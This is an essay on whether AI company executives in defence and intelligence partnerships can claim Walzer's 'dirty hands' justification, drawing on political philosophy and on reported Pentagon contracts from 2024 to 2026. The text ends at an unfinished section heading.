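# AI executives, national-security partnerships and the problem of dirty hands

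## What dirty hands means and why it is tied to public office

In political philosophy, a person has dirty hands when they do a serious moral wrong because it is, all things considered, the right or necessary thing to do. The phrase comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently, and the philosophers who took it up have written mostly about people in government. Since 2024 the leading AI companies have taken on defence and intelligence work and described it as necessary to national security. Executives who hold no public office can now offer the same justification that ministers have long given for their wrongs.

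In a hypothetical case, the chief executive of an AI company gives an intelligence agency a model that reads the private messages of several million people, nearly all of them under no suspicion, to find a handful planning an attack. The model makes mistakes, and the police detain some innocent people for weeks. When a journalist asks about them, the executive does not deny the harm but says the country needed it. A minister who gave that reply would be making a claim that philosophers have argued over for fifty years. Whether an executive can make it too depends on what the claim is and why so many people have tied it to public office.

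### Two politicians who do wrong

The modern discussion starts with *Political Action* (1973), in which the American political theorist Michael Walzer imagines two politicians. One is a candidate with a record of sticking to his principles, who ought to win his election but must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss to do so. The boss, a local organiser who controls votes, wants a say in school construction contracts for the next four years in return. The candidate puts off his aides and refuses even to work out how the deal would affect the campaign. His scruples are respectable, because the deal is dishonest, some supporters back him because they think he would never make one like it, and he may suspect that he wants the office more than the cause. If enough depends on the election, Walzer still hopes that the candidate will make the deal, and wants this man to make it precisely because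 he has scruples about it.

The other politician wins office on a promise to end a long colonial war. He goes to the colonial capital to open talks with the rebels and finds a terrorist campaign under way there. He must first decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. The bombs are set to go off within twenty-four hours. He orders the torture, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and said so, often and angrily, when he was running for office.

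Walzer holds that the politician was right to give the order but is still guilty of a moral crime. He compares the politician with a soldier in St Augustine who grieves at having to kill in a just war. Augustine thought the killing sad but not wrong, so grief was all anyone could ask of the soldier. The public may expect more than grief from the politician because he has done wrong.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would say that both men compared two bad outcomes, chose the less bad one and did nothing wrong, however unpleasant it felt. Walzer replies with the example of a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he has killed. For a soldier who thinks the execution just, the blanks are a kindness, because they ease a bad feeling about something he is not guilty of. Another soldier believes that the prisoner is innocent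 but takes part anyway, for some overriding political reason. If he seriously believes this, the blanks cannot comfort him, because he knows that he is guilty whichever rifle he was given. The rule against killing the innocent still applies when he has good reason to break it, and a lesser-evil calculation cannot account for that.

Dirty hands also differs from an ordinary excuse. An excuse typically admits a fault and a justification typically denies one, a distinction Walzer takes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A clerk who falsifies a record because his manager threatened to sack him has an excuse, but he still should not have done it. The leader with dirty hands also admits a fault, yet maintains that he ought to have acted as he did. This strains Austin's distinction, since a justified act should need no excuse. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty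 Hands* argues that the tradition is best read as claiming a justification, and that it loses most of its interest if it offers only an excuse.

In practice it is harder to tell dirty hands from plain corruption. A candidate who trades school contracts for votes because he likes being important is simply corrupt, but from outside his deal looks the same as the honest candidate's. Motives can also be mixed. Walzer grants that a politician cannot serve the public without serving himself, because success brings him power and glory. The imagined executive is open to the same suspicion, since the company earns money from the model. Private gain cannot by itself rule out a claim to dirty hands, or no politician could ever make one, but the public reason for the act has to be sufficient without it.

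### What the agent still owes

Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what stays with an agent after a justified wrong. It may be guilt, a debt to the victim or a duty to repair the damage. Walzer writes mainly of guilt, though he notes that Robert Nozick had suggested a duty to make reparations. The executive would at least owe something to the people the police wrongly detained, even though the country needed the model.

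Walzer thinks remorse alone is not enough, and he explains why through three writers. Machiavelli taught that a ruler must learn how not to be good, but he named no penalty for it and promised glory to those who succeed. The sociologist Max Weber saw the politician as a tragic figure who suffers for what he does. Walzer distrusts this suffering because the politician decides for himself how much he should suffer, and nobody else can check that he does. He prefers Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill and then accept execution. Without the play's extremism, the idea is close to civil disobedience, in which a person breaks a rule for good reasons and accepts the punishment. In his view, a leader who commits a definite crime should receive a definite punishment, which would leave his hands about as clean as human hands can be.

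The state punishes people who break the law for moral reasons, but Walzer admits that there is usually no authority, short of a priest, to punish officials who break moral rules for reasons of state. Other philosophers doubt that punishment makes sense here at all. Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, object that it is unfair to blame someone for doing what he had to do. Their objection to punishment does not rule out a weaker demand, that the leader admit the wrong and make amends to those who suffered it.

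A more radical objection is that the idea is incoherent, because the same act cannot be both right and wrong. Kai Nielsen, in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007), holds that a leader who chooses the lesser of two evils has done no wrong and feels guilty without being guilty. Defenders of moral remainder, including Stephen de Wijze in *Are ‘Dirty Hands’ Possible?* (2022), answer that the conflict is real because the best available choice can still wrong a particular person, and its benefits to others do not cancel that person's complaint.

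### From an election to a supreme emergency

In 1973, Walzer wrote that it is often right to get one's hands dirty in politics, and he thought an important election could be reason enough. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he considered a far graver wrong and required far more to justify it.

The wrong was the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War, which killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. British bombers could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study indicated that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Britain had no other offensive weapon then, so it could either bomb whole cities or give up attacking Germany for the time being.

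Walzer borrows Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for such a situation, a threat to a community's survival so grave that its leaders may override the deepest moral rules. The danger must be both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. The prospect of military defeat does not qualify by itself. Leaders must have looked for alternatives and taken the best advice they could get, and their sense of the danger must not be hysterical or self-serving. Walzer thinks Britain was in a supreme emergency from about the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. By then, the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and there were other ways to win it. Most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after that point, and he finds no moral justification for their deaths.

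Walzer also discusses some people who held no office. Scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress. Walzer thinks this discovery ended the scientists' own supreme emergency, but the programme they had helped to launch continued. They had no political power and could not control how the bomb was used. The United States dropped it on Japan, which in his view had never posed a threat like the Nazi one.

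Walzer joined the two ideas in *Emergency Ethics*, a 1988 lecture at the US Air Force Academy reprinted in 2004. On this later view, leaders may dirty their hands only when "the ongoingness of the community" is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neither politician in his original examples would meet this condition. The community's survival did not depend on the deal over school contracts, and the bombs in the apartment buildings might kill hundreds of people but would not destroy the community.

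The two thresholds also lead to opposite judgments of the imagined executive. Under the 1973 standard, stopping an attack on a crowded railway station might justify the wrong done to the people whose messages the model read. Under the later standard it could not, because countries survive such attacks. Walzer's later wording is general, so it gives little support to keeping the strict test for killing in war and the looser one for peacetime politics. Anyone who defends a wrong in the name of national security therefore has to say how much danger the country was in. Who may declare that the danger has crossed either threshold is a separate dispute.

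### Why office matters

The problem of dirty hands is tied to public office partly because politicians act for other people. A business serves its customers' interests, but a politician, as Walzer observes, claims to act on everyone's behalf and in their name. When he lies or strikes bargains, he says he does it for them. If that claim is true, some of the responsibility may pass to the citizens, although philosophers disagree about how citizens could have authorised the wrong.

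Politicians also command force. They tax, license and forbid, and they can use violence against foreigners and their own citizens. Few private people have the means to do wrong on that scale. Walzer finds something presumptuous in people who trust their own judgement enough to seek such power every day, and he thinks the public is right to be a little afraid of them.

The supreme emergency argument rests on a weightier reason, the responsibility of leaders for their community's safety. A private person who dies because he refuses to kill an innocent sacrifices his own life, but a head of government who refuses may sacrifice millions of people who never agreed to it. Walzer says that leaders may give up their own lives to uphold the moral law, but not the lives of their countrymen. He allows individuals to attack only their attackers, even to save themselves. He admits that he may not be able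 to explain why communities may do more. He thinks the reason cannot be numbers, because then large nations would be entitled to do more than small ones.

People who stand for office also choose the job, knowing roughly what it may demand. Politicians often argue that they have no right to keep their hands clean. Walzer thinks this may well be true of them, but that everyone else probably does have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. An AI executive who seeks military work has given up some of that right, though without standing for election.

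The problem of dirty hands can also arise outside politics. Walzer allowed that people can get their hands dirty in private life and sometimes should, and Leo Zaibert, in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands* (2023), argues that politicians are not the only people who act for others, enjoy power or are dangerous. So an executive can face a tragic choice and carry guilt for it afterwards. It takes a further argument to show that the executive made the choice for the public, with the wider permission that a public role may bring.

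That step requires a public mandate, meaning authority to act in the public's name that comes from a legitimate process and can be withdrawn by the public. An elected president has one, as does an official the president lawfully appoints. Power alone does not confer it. Some call a private person or firm a quasi-state actor if it makes decisions that states normally keep for themselves, such as who may use a weapon or a surveillance tool. The imagined executive became one by deciding which agency would get the model and on what terms. Some of the reasons for linking dirty hands to office then begin to apply, since the decision exposes millions of people to the power of the police. But nobody has yet shown that the executive acted in those people's name.

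There are two views on whether a partnership with government gives an AI executive the public mandate the executive otherwise lacks. On the first view, it does. The agency asks for the model, the law permits its use and elected leaders can end the arrangement, so the executive shares in their authority and may claim dirty hands, along with the guilt and the penalty. On the second view, the mandate stays with the officials, and the partnership only makes it harder to tell who is accountable to the public, because the company and the agency can each refer questions to the other.

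## How AI companies work with defence and intelligence agencies

What a partnership involves partly determines whether it can pass a public mandate to an executive. A national-security partnership is any standing tie between an AI company and defence or intelligence agencies. Most of the money moves through contracts, but executives also hold security clearances, advise government departments and, in a few cases, serve as part-time army officers. The companies that build the leading AI models had few such ties at the start of 2024.

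### From bans on military use to classified networks

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models, but it still forbade customers to develop weapons with them or use them to hurt people. According to OpenAI employees whose accounts TechRadar reported, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) had already used the models through Microsoft while the ban was in force. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and its own military contract.

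Other companies loosened their rules over the following year. In June 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, the year it decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

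In November 2024 two companies made much wider use possible. Meta offered its Llama models to US national-security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run these models, so an agency doesn't need Meta's help to use them. Three days later Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Palantir would offer Claude inside its own software, on Amazon servers that the government had approved for secret information, so Anthropic would reach the military as Palantir's supplier. Fortune (2024) reported that month that the military's generative AI projects still seemed to be mostly small trials.

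In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced direct contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each was worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon did not commit to spending that much. The companies were to develop AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, for military, intelligence and administrative work.

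Anthropic's award was a two-year prototype agreement called an "other transaction". Such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchasing. Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the two sides must therefore negotiate the safeguards and dispute procedures that the rulebook would normally supply.

The four companies agreed to do much more than supply software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which the outlet sued to obtain. Under the contracts, the companies brief the Pentagon on what their models can do and where the technology is heading. They also comment on its strategy for adopting AI and join its staff in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. In return, the Pentagon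 can brief them on military operations, threats and its own plans. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries of the United States use AI.

The practical reason for this exchange is that AI companies lack classified knowledge of threats and officials lack the expertise to see how models fail, as Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, argues in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026). She wants the companies to inform the military's rules without taking over its decisions. The contracts partly do this, but they also have each company advising the Pentagon on a strategy for adopting the kind of product it sells. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks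 of their own products is a conflict of interest.

The relationship changed again in early 2026. In January, Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, with no further limits from the company. Anthropic refused to give up its limits, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. The designation bars the supplier from covered defence work. At about the same time, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems.

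On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX by then included xAI (letter from Senator Warren's office, July 2026). The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and gives no prices. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that even basic facts are often hidden from Congress and the public, including which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they are safe and effective.

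Several of the same companies also supply GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for more routine work. Over 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used it by May. Google's Gemini was available there first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it at the end of August. *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the government had accredited the versions added in August for sensitive but unclassified information.

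As far as public announcements show, the eight classified-network agreements are still in force in December 2026. The 2025 awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI should run until mid-2027 if they have the same two-year term as Anthropic's. Meta has none of these agreements, but agencies can keep using the Llama models it has released.

The Pentagon terminated its $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the move from Claude to other models on classified systems was about 90 per cent complete. He expected to finish by the end of that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

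On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has since asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree. The exclusion does not cover the whole government. After an earlier round of rulings in April, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could still work with other agencies and that defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

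### What each tie lets an executive do

AI companies' ties to defence and intelligence agencies include contracts, which bind a company, and military commissions, which bind a person. The difference matters for dirty hands because an executive who claims to have acted for the public needs a public mandate, and some ties come much closer than others to giving one.

| Tie | Example | What the executive may do | Oath of office? | Who can end it | To whom the executive answers |
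|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | The July 2025 awards | Sell and support models; advise on their use | No | The government; the company, if the terms allow | The company's board. The company answers to the agency |
| Security clearance | OpenAI staff who support classified work | See the secrets that the work requires | No, but the holder signs a secrecy agreement | The government or the holder, though the duty of secrecy continues | Government security officials, for the handling of secrets |
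| Seat on a government advisory board | The Department of Homeland Security's AI board, 2024–25 | Recommend policy | Depends on the type of appointment | The department or the member | The department, for the advice |
| Former official on a company's board | Paul Nakasone at OpenAI | Vote on company decisions | No | Whoever appoints the directors, or the director | The company |
| Reserve commission | The Army's Detachment 201 | Advise the Army as an officer | Yes | The government; the officer may ask to resign | Army superiors, while on duty |
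| Informal request | The National Security Agency's reported request in late 2026 for a pause in cryptography research | Agree or refuse | No | Either side, at any time | Nobody in government |

The reserve commission is the form of partnership closest to public office. In June 2025 the US Army set up Detachment 201, a small unit of technology executives, and made its first four members lieutenant colonels. They were Andrew Bosworth and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. All four swore to support and defend the Constitution. The Army expected each to serve about 120 hours a year, and military law applies to them while they are on duty.

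These executives hold a public appointment that the government can withdraw, but it covers only their service to the Army. The oath makes it easier to say that Bosworth serves the public for a few weeks a year. But when he decides what Meta will build for a military customer, he acts as a Meta executive, and no general can order him to choose differently.

Advisory boards have less formal power. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia to a board that could only make recommendations on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, which shows how easily a government can end such ties. Advisers who join a federal committee as temporary government employees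 generally take an oath, while those who represent an industry do not.

Former officials also join AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, led the National Security Agency until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. In August 2025, Anthropic created an advisory council of former officials and legislators, including Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary. Such people know how the government works, and officials may trust a company more because of them. But they no longer have public authority, and a director's legal duties are to the company.

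Executives with security clearance may feel better placed than the public to judge a danger after seeing classified evidence. Their clearance does not authorise them to act on that judgement for the government. They also usually cannot share the evidence with customers, employees or voters, or even with company directors who lack clearance.

Contracts are the most important tie in practice, and they leave military decisions with the military. After OpenAI signed its agreement in February 2026, Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions" (quoted in Tillipman). An executive still decides whether to sign, which models to offer and what technical safeguards to build in, and these choices can shape what the military is able to do.

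Ending a contract can be harder for the company than for the government. Federal agencies can usually terminate a contract when it suits them, while a company's right to leave an "other transaction" agreement depends on what it negotiated. Even a clear right to leave may be of little use. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude and that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

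The chain can be even longer when the model reaches the military through another company. Anthropic's 2025 award was a direct agreement with the Pentagon, but soldiers also used Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that grew out of Project Maven. In such arrangements, a separate commercial contract between the two companies may govern how the model is used, and the public is even less likely to see that contract than the one with the Pentagon.

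Informal requests leave the weakest record of who made a decision. When an agency asks an executive for a favour, it gives no order and no contract defines the task, so the agency and the executive can each later say that the decision was the other's.

### How far the companies depend on the government

The 2025 awards were small compared with the companies' other income. Spread evenly over two years, $200 million is $100 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so a full year's payment would have been about 0.025 per cent of its revenue. Press estimates put OpenAI's revenue that year at about $13 billion and Anthropic's at between $4 billion and $5 billion, so the maximum share was under 1 per cent for OpenAI and around 2 per cent for Anthropic.

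The contract mattered more to xAI. Its AI products earned less than $500 million in 2025, by press estimates, so $100 million would be more than a fifth of that revenue. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, a long-standing contractor to NASA and the Pentagon. Palantir depends much more on the US government, which supplied about $1.9 billion of its $4.5 billion revenue in 2025, or some 41 per cent.

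The share of a company's revenue that comes from government affects how freely its executives can refuse government work. In *Non-State Entities and National Security* (2026), Kris contrasts traditional arms makers, which live mainly on sales to the US government and approved foreign militaries, with technology companies, which earn their money from civilian and foreign customers and can therefore afford to defy the government. Civilian industry has also paid for most of the development of AI, as Bowne notes in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its buying procedures.

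Google and OpenAI could easily have done without the 2025 contract, so an executive at either company could not defend it as necessary for survival and would have to argue that the work was right. A clerk who falsifies a record to keep his job can at least offer pressure as an excuse.

The government can hurt even a company that barely depends on its purchases, because other customers may follow its lead or need its approval for their own contracts. Anthropic says its designation as a supply chain risk has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. That is at least ten times the maximum value of the contract it lost. An executive deciding whether to refuse the Pentagon now has to consider that risk too.

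The Pentagon can also become dependent on AI companies. Michael told reporters that it had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", and that this would have been a mistake whichever company had made the model. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can replace any of them more easily. An executive would also find it harder to argue that the country's safety depends on their company's help, since a competitor can do the work.

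### How executives described the work before 2026

Executives described AI as a matter of national security well before the largest agreements. In July 2024 Altman published an opinion article in the Washington Post titled "Who will control the future of AI?" He set out two possible futures, one in which the United States and its allies lead in AI and spread its benefits, and another in which authoritarian governments use it to strengthen their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He also asked for public policies to support more data centres and power plants, which OpenAI needed for its business.

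Amodei was more tentative in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". His best guess was that a coalition of democracies should try to gain a lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" while offering to share the technology's benefits with countries that joined it. Anthropic announced its arrangement with Palantir and Amazon the following month.

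Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, made the strongest claim about duty in *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. They argue that Silicon Valley's engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation" because the country made their success possible. Karp has also been unusually plain about what the work involves, telling investors in February 2025 that Palantir existed partly to frighten enemies when necessary, and on occasion to kill them.

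Altman, Amodei and Karp do not claim to have dirty hands in these passages, because none of them says that his company will do wrong. Altman and Amodei present military strength as a means to a freer world. Karp speaks of killing enemies, which many people think a just war permits. He is closer to Augustine's grieving soldier than to Walzer's politician who orders torture. For the argument from dirty hands to apply, an executive would have to name the people the work wrongs and admit that they have grounds for complaint.

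The danger these executives describe also differs from the one Britain faced in 1940. They write about a rivalry that may last for years and what an authoritarian power might do if it led in AI. That may be a good reason to arm a democracy, but it falls short of Walzer's supreme emergency, which requires imminent danger. Karp's argument from gratitude does not depend on an emergency, so it would apply to engineers in a fairly safe country too.

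Officials now use the same language. In a May 2026 announcement, the Pentagon called American leadership in AI "indispensable to national security" and described this as a conviction it shares with its eight partners. When a government agrees that the work is necessary, an executive no longer relies on private judgement alone. But the announcement also publicised agreements that both sides had just signed, and it does not address which harms the need would justify.

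### How foreign observers see the companies

Some foreign observers saw American AI companies as part of the state before most of these contracts existed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes Xiao's research on how Chinese military researchers interpreted AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. According to Xiao, the researchers regularly linked the company's abilities to American power and "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

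AlphaGo was a civilian project by DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought, but the Chinese researchers connected it with Washington even without a defence contract. Patell and Guest warn that adversaries may believe the government and AI companies have close ties even where the ties are weak. They worry that a rival could see American AI as a threat to its survival and take extreme action to stop it. If they are right, an executive's decisions could endanger the public whether or not the public had given the executive any authority.

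Kris reports that European officials increasingly describe large technology companies as independent geopolitical actors whose interests may conflict with those of states. In December 2025 the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned that control over advanced technologies was "shifting from states to corporations, and sometimes to individuals".

The two perceptions fit the two views of partnership well. A Chinese officer who treats Google as an arm of the US government assumes that the company and the state act together, while the head of MI6 worries that they may not. Whether an executive acts with a public mandate depends on what Americans and their institutions have authorised, not on either perception. With or without that mandate, a foreign army might treat a company's data centre as a military target, and the executive who signed the contract would have helped to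 put it at risk.

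## The case that executives act on the public's behalf

Many people who do the public's work hold no public office. Private companies, for example, run prisons and build warships for the state, and some may share the authority of the officials who hired them. If so, an AI executive might share it too. The executive would then have a borrowed mandate, a public mandate that a private person claims through a tie to government, without being elected or appointed to office.

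The argument for such a mandate is a reconstruction. It draws on philosophers who wrote about citizens, politicians and other people who act for someone else, and who did not have AI executives in mind. It runs as follows:

1. Citizens authorise public officials to do things for them that private persons may not do.
2. Officials can pass some of these tasks to people outside government, along with some of the permissions that belong to the tasks.
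3. A national-security partnership passes on a task in this way.
4. An executive who acts within the partnership therefore acts for the public, and if the task requires a serious wrong, the executive can have dirty hands in the same sense as a minister.

### What citizens authorise

A private person who locked up a stranger would be a kidnapper, but a judge can send a stranger to prison because judges act for the public under its laws. The British philosopher Martin Hollis thought that the same link ties citizens to the wrongs of their politicians. He wrote that politicians' authority ultimately comes from the people, and that "When their hands get dirty, so do ours" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

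In *Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public*, Archard (2013) also argues that a public which authorises politicians to act in its name may share their dirty hands. He relies on two divisions of labour. The political one rests on the fairly uncontroversial idea that a community works better if it divides up its tasks, including governing. Because this does not show what the people who govern may do, Archard adds a moral division of labour, in which different jobs carry different permissions and duties. A defence lawyer, for example, keeps a client's secrets even when revealing them would better serve impartial justice. Dennis Thompson goes further, holding that a politician with dirty hands acts with the citizens' consent and on their principles.

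The moral division of labour explains everyday permissions better than exceptional ones. A counsellor at the University of California at Berkeley learned that a client planned to kill a young woman. He broke confidentiality to tell the police, who investigated and took no further action, and the client killed her. A court later held that the counsellor should also have warned the woman or her family. As in this case, the special duties of a profession usually give way in an emergency to the general duty to protect life. A leader with dirty hands claims instead that the duties of the job override the general rule against harming the innocent.

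Walzer answers that political leaders exist to keep their community safe, so their job is unlike a counsellor's. Even if he is right about political leaders, running an AI company is not that kind of job, so an executive who wants the exceptional permission has to get it from someone who already holds it.

### How officials could pass their authority on

A homeowner can authorise an estate agent to sell a house. When the agent finds a buyer and signs the papers, the owner has sold the house. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, calls the owner the principal and the agent the proxy, and treats the authorisation and the sale as two parts of one action that both people intend. If they knowingly sell a defective house, both deserve blame. The duty to compensate normally falls on the owner if the agent acted within that authority, and on the agent if not.

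A proxy can sometimes appoint another proxy. In one of Garcia-Godinez's examples, a trade union authorises its steward to authorise a consulting company to run surveys. For an AI company to act on the public's behalf, it would need a longer chain of authorisation, from citizens to the state, then to a defence agency, then to the company. Garcia-Godinez accepts that states can authorise private organisations to act for them, within the limits of their constitutions, and mentions CoreCivic, an American private prison company.

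The power to act for someone is different from permission to do what would normally be wrong, and the executive needs both. Bazargan-Forward (2018) argues that one person can hand such a permission to another. Suppose you and two strangers are drowning, and you can save either yourself or the two of them. You may save yourself, because everyone may give some extra weight to their own life. A passing rescuer has no such reason to prefer you. On this view, you can hand your permission to the rescuer, who may then save you instead of the strangers.

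By extension, citizens might give their government their own permission to put their safety ahead of other people's, and the government might pass it to a company. That would help to explain why an executive may favour one country's population. But the drowning example is about whom to save. A swimmer may leave two strangers to drown but may not push them under to stay afloat, and so can hardly give a proxy permission to do that. Most cases of dirty hands involve harming people, so the permission would have to come from something other than each citizen's right to favour their own life. The best candidate is officials' special responsibility for the community's safety, which is the part of his account that Walzer found hardest to explain.

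Another difficulty is that citizens seem unable to authorise a wrong. Garcia-Godinez holds that a principal can authorise only what the principal has the right to do. Someone who orders a murder has not authorised it, since no one had the right to commit it. If citizens cannot authorise wrongs either, nobody could have dirty hands on their behalf.

Those who think an executive can act on an official's mandate can reply that a dirty-hands act is right, all things considered, even though it wrongs somebody. If an official is permitted to commit such an act, the official can ask someone else to carry it out, and that person then shares the moral remainder, the responsibility for the wrong that persists even when the act was right. This reply works only if the official is correct that the act is justified. A minister who exaggerated the danger had no permission to pass on, and an executive who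 trusted the minister in good faith has at best an excuse.

### Whether a partnership passes authority on

Not everyone who works for a principal is a proxy. Garcia-Godinez contrasts the estate agent with an ordinary employee, who is contracted to provide services. The employer may be liable for the employee's negligence, but the conduct is still the employee's own. A company that sells the Pentagon a finished model looks more like this employee than like the estate agent, because it has promised a service and nobody has asked it to decide anything for the public. Altman's remark to OpenAI staff that they do not make operational decisions supports this reading, since an executive who leaves every public decision to the military does not exercise the military's authority.

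The premise is more plausible when an agency hands over part of the task itself. Suppose an agency asks a company to adapt a model to the agency's classified images, choose the level of confidence at which the model flags a building, and keep adjusting the model as the war goes on. The company's staff are then making some of the choices that military analysts used to make. A single contract may therefore pass on authority for some of an executive's decisions but not others. Some theorists deny that a private firm can ever do certain public tasks in the public's name. If they are right, the premise fails for those tasks however officials word the contract.

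One conception of dirty hands, which suits an authorised agent particularly well, treats the dirt as the discomfort of acting for other people when the job requires something distasteful but morally correct. The agent feels the discomfort, but responsibility may lie with the people the agent represents. This view avoids the puzzle of how one act can be both right and wrong, but it implies that the agent has committed no wrong and may owe the victims nothing. The discomfort also does not show that the agent had authority, because an executive who wrongly believed they had a mandate would feel just as uncomfortable.

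### Ten mistakes or twenty

A hypothetical example shows what a mandate would add to an ordinary comparison of harms. A democracy is at war, and its defence ministry asks an AI executive to supply a model to analyse possible targets. The air force has flagged 500 sites and will strike every one the model confirms as military. The company's model would wrongly confirm 10 civilian buildings. If the executive refuses, the ministry will use a rival company's model, which would wrongly confirm 20.

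The comparison gives the executive a strong reason to agree, because the error rate falls from 4 per cent to 2 per cent and the air force mistakenly bombs 10 civilian buildings instead of 20. But the same reason would apply to someone with no mandate. A hacker who secretly replaced the rival's model with the better one would prevent the same ten mistakes, yet most people would still think the hacker had no right to decide how the air force picks its targets.

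The totals also don't show who gets hurt. If the 10 buildings are all among the 20, the better model spares 10 buildings and leaves nobody worse off than the rival's model would have. If the two lists have no building in common, the difference is still 10 buildings, but the better model spares all 20 and destroys 10 others, and some families die who would have lived if the executive had refused. Somebody has then moved the danger from one group of people to another, and it matters whether that person had any authority to do so.

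The comparison also does not show how many sites the air force should strike, and a faster and more accurate model may lead it to strike more. At a 2 per cent error rate, 1,000 strikes would hit 20 civilian buildings, as many as the rival's model would have hit with 500, and 1,200 strikes would hit 24. The ministry decides how to use the better model, and the executive cannot promise that it will save lives without knowing what the ministry will do.

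With a mandate, the executive would be carrying out a decision about the war that officials had already made for the public, instead of making a private choice about whose homes to put at risk. The public would share the duty to compensate the families. Walzer thinks politicians may have less freedom to refuse merely to keep their hands clean, and the same would apply to the executive. A private supplier can turn down the work because it is horrible, but someone who has accepted a public task needs a stronger reason to abandon it.

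The families live in another country and took no part in authorising anyone, so the citizens' mandate would do little to answer their complaints. They can still complain to the executive, the minister and the pilots alike.

The executive's hands may not be dirty in this example. The executive foresees the ten mistakes but does not intend them, and the air force drops the bombs. Jennifer Rubenstein, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, studied a similar problem among aid organisations in refugee camps. Armed groups exploited the food and medicine the organisations brought, so staying helped prolong the fighting, but leaving meant abandoning people in need. Rubenstein says that such organisations have "spattered hands", because other people's actions dirty them.

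An executive who only sells the model may be in the same position as the aid organisations. A borrowed mandate would bring the executive closer to true dirty hands, because a person authorised to take part in the public's action cannot treat the bombing as entirely someone else's doing. An executive who claims a mandate to justify the work therefore accepts more of the blame for it.

### The debt collector and the captain

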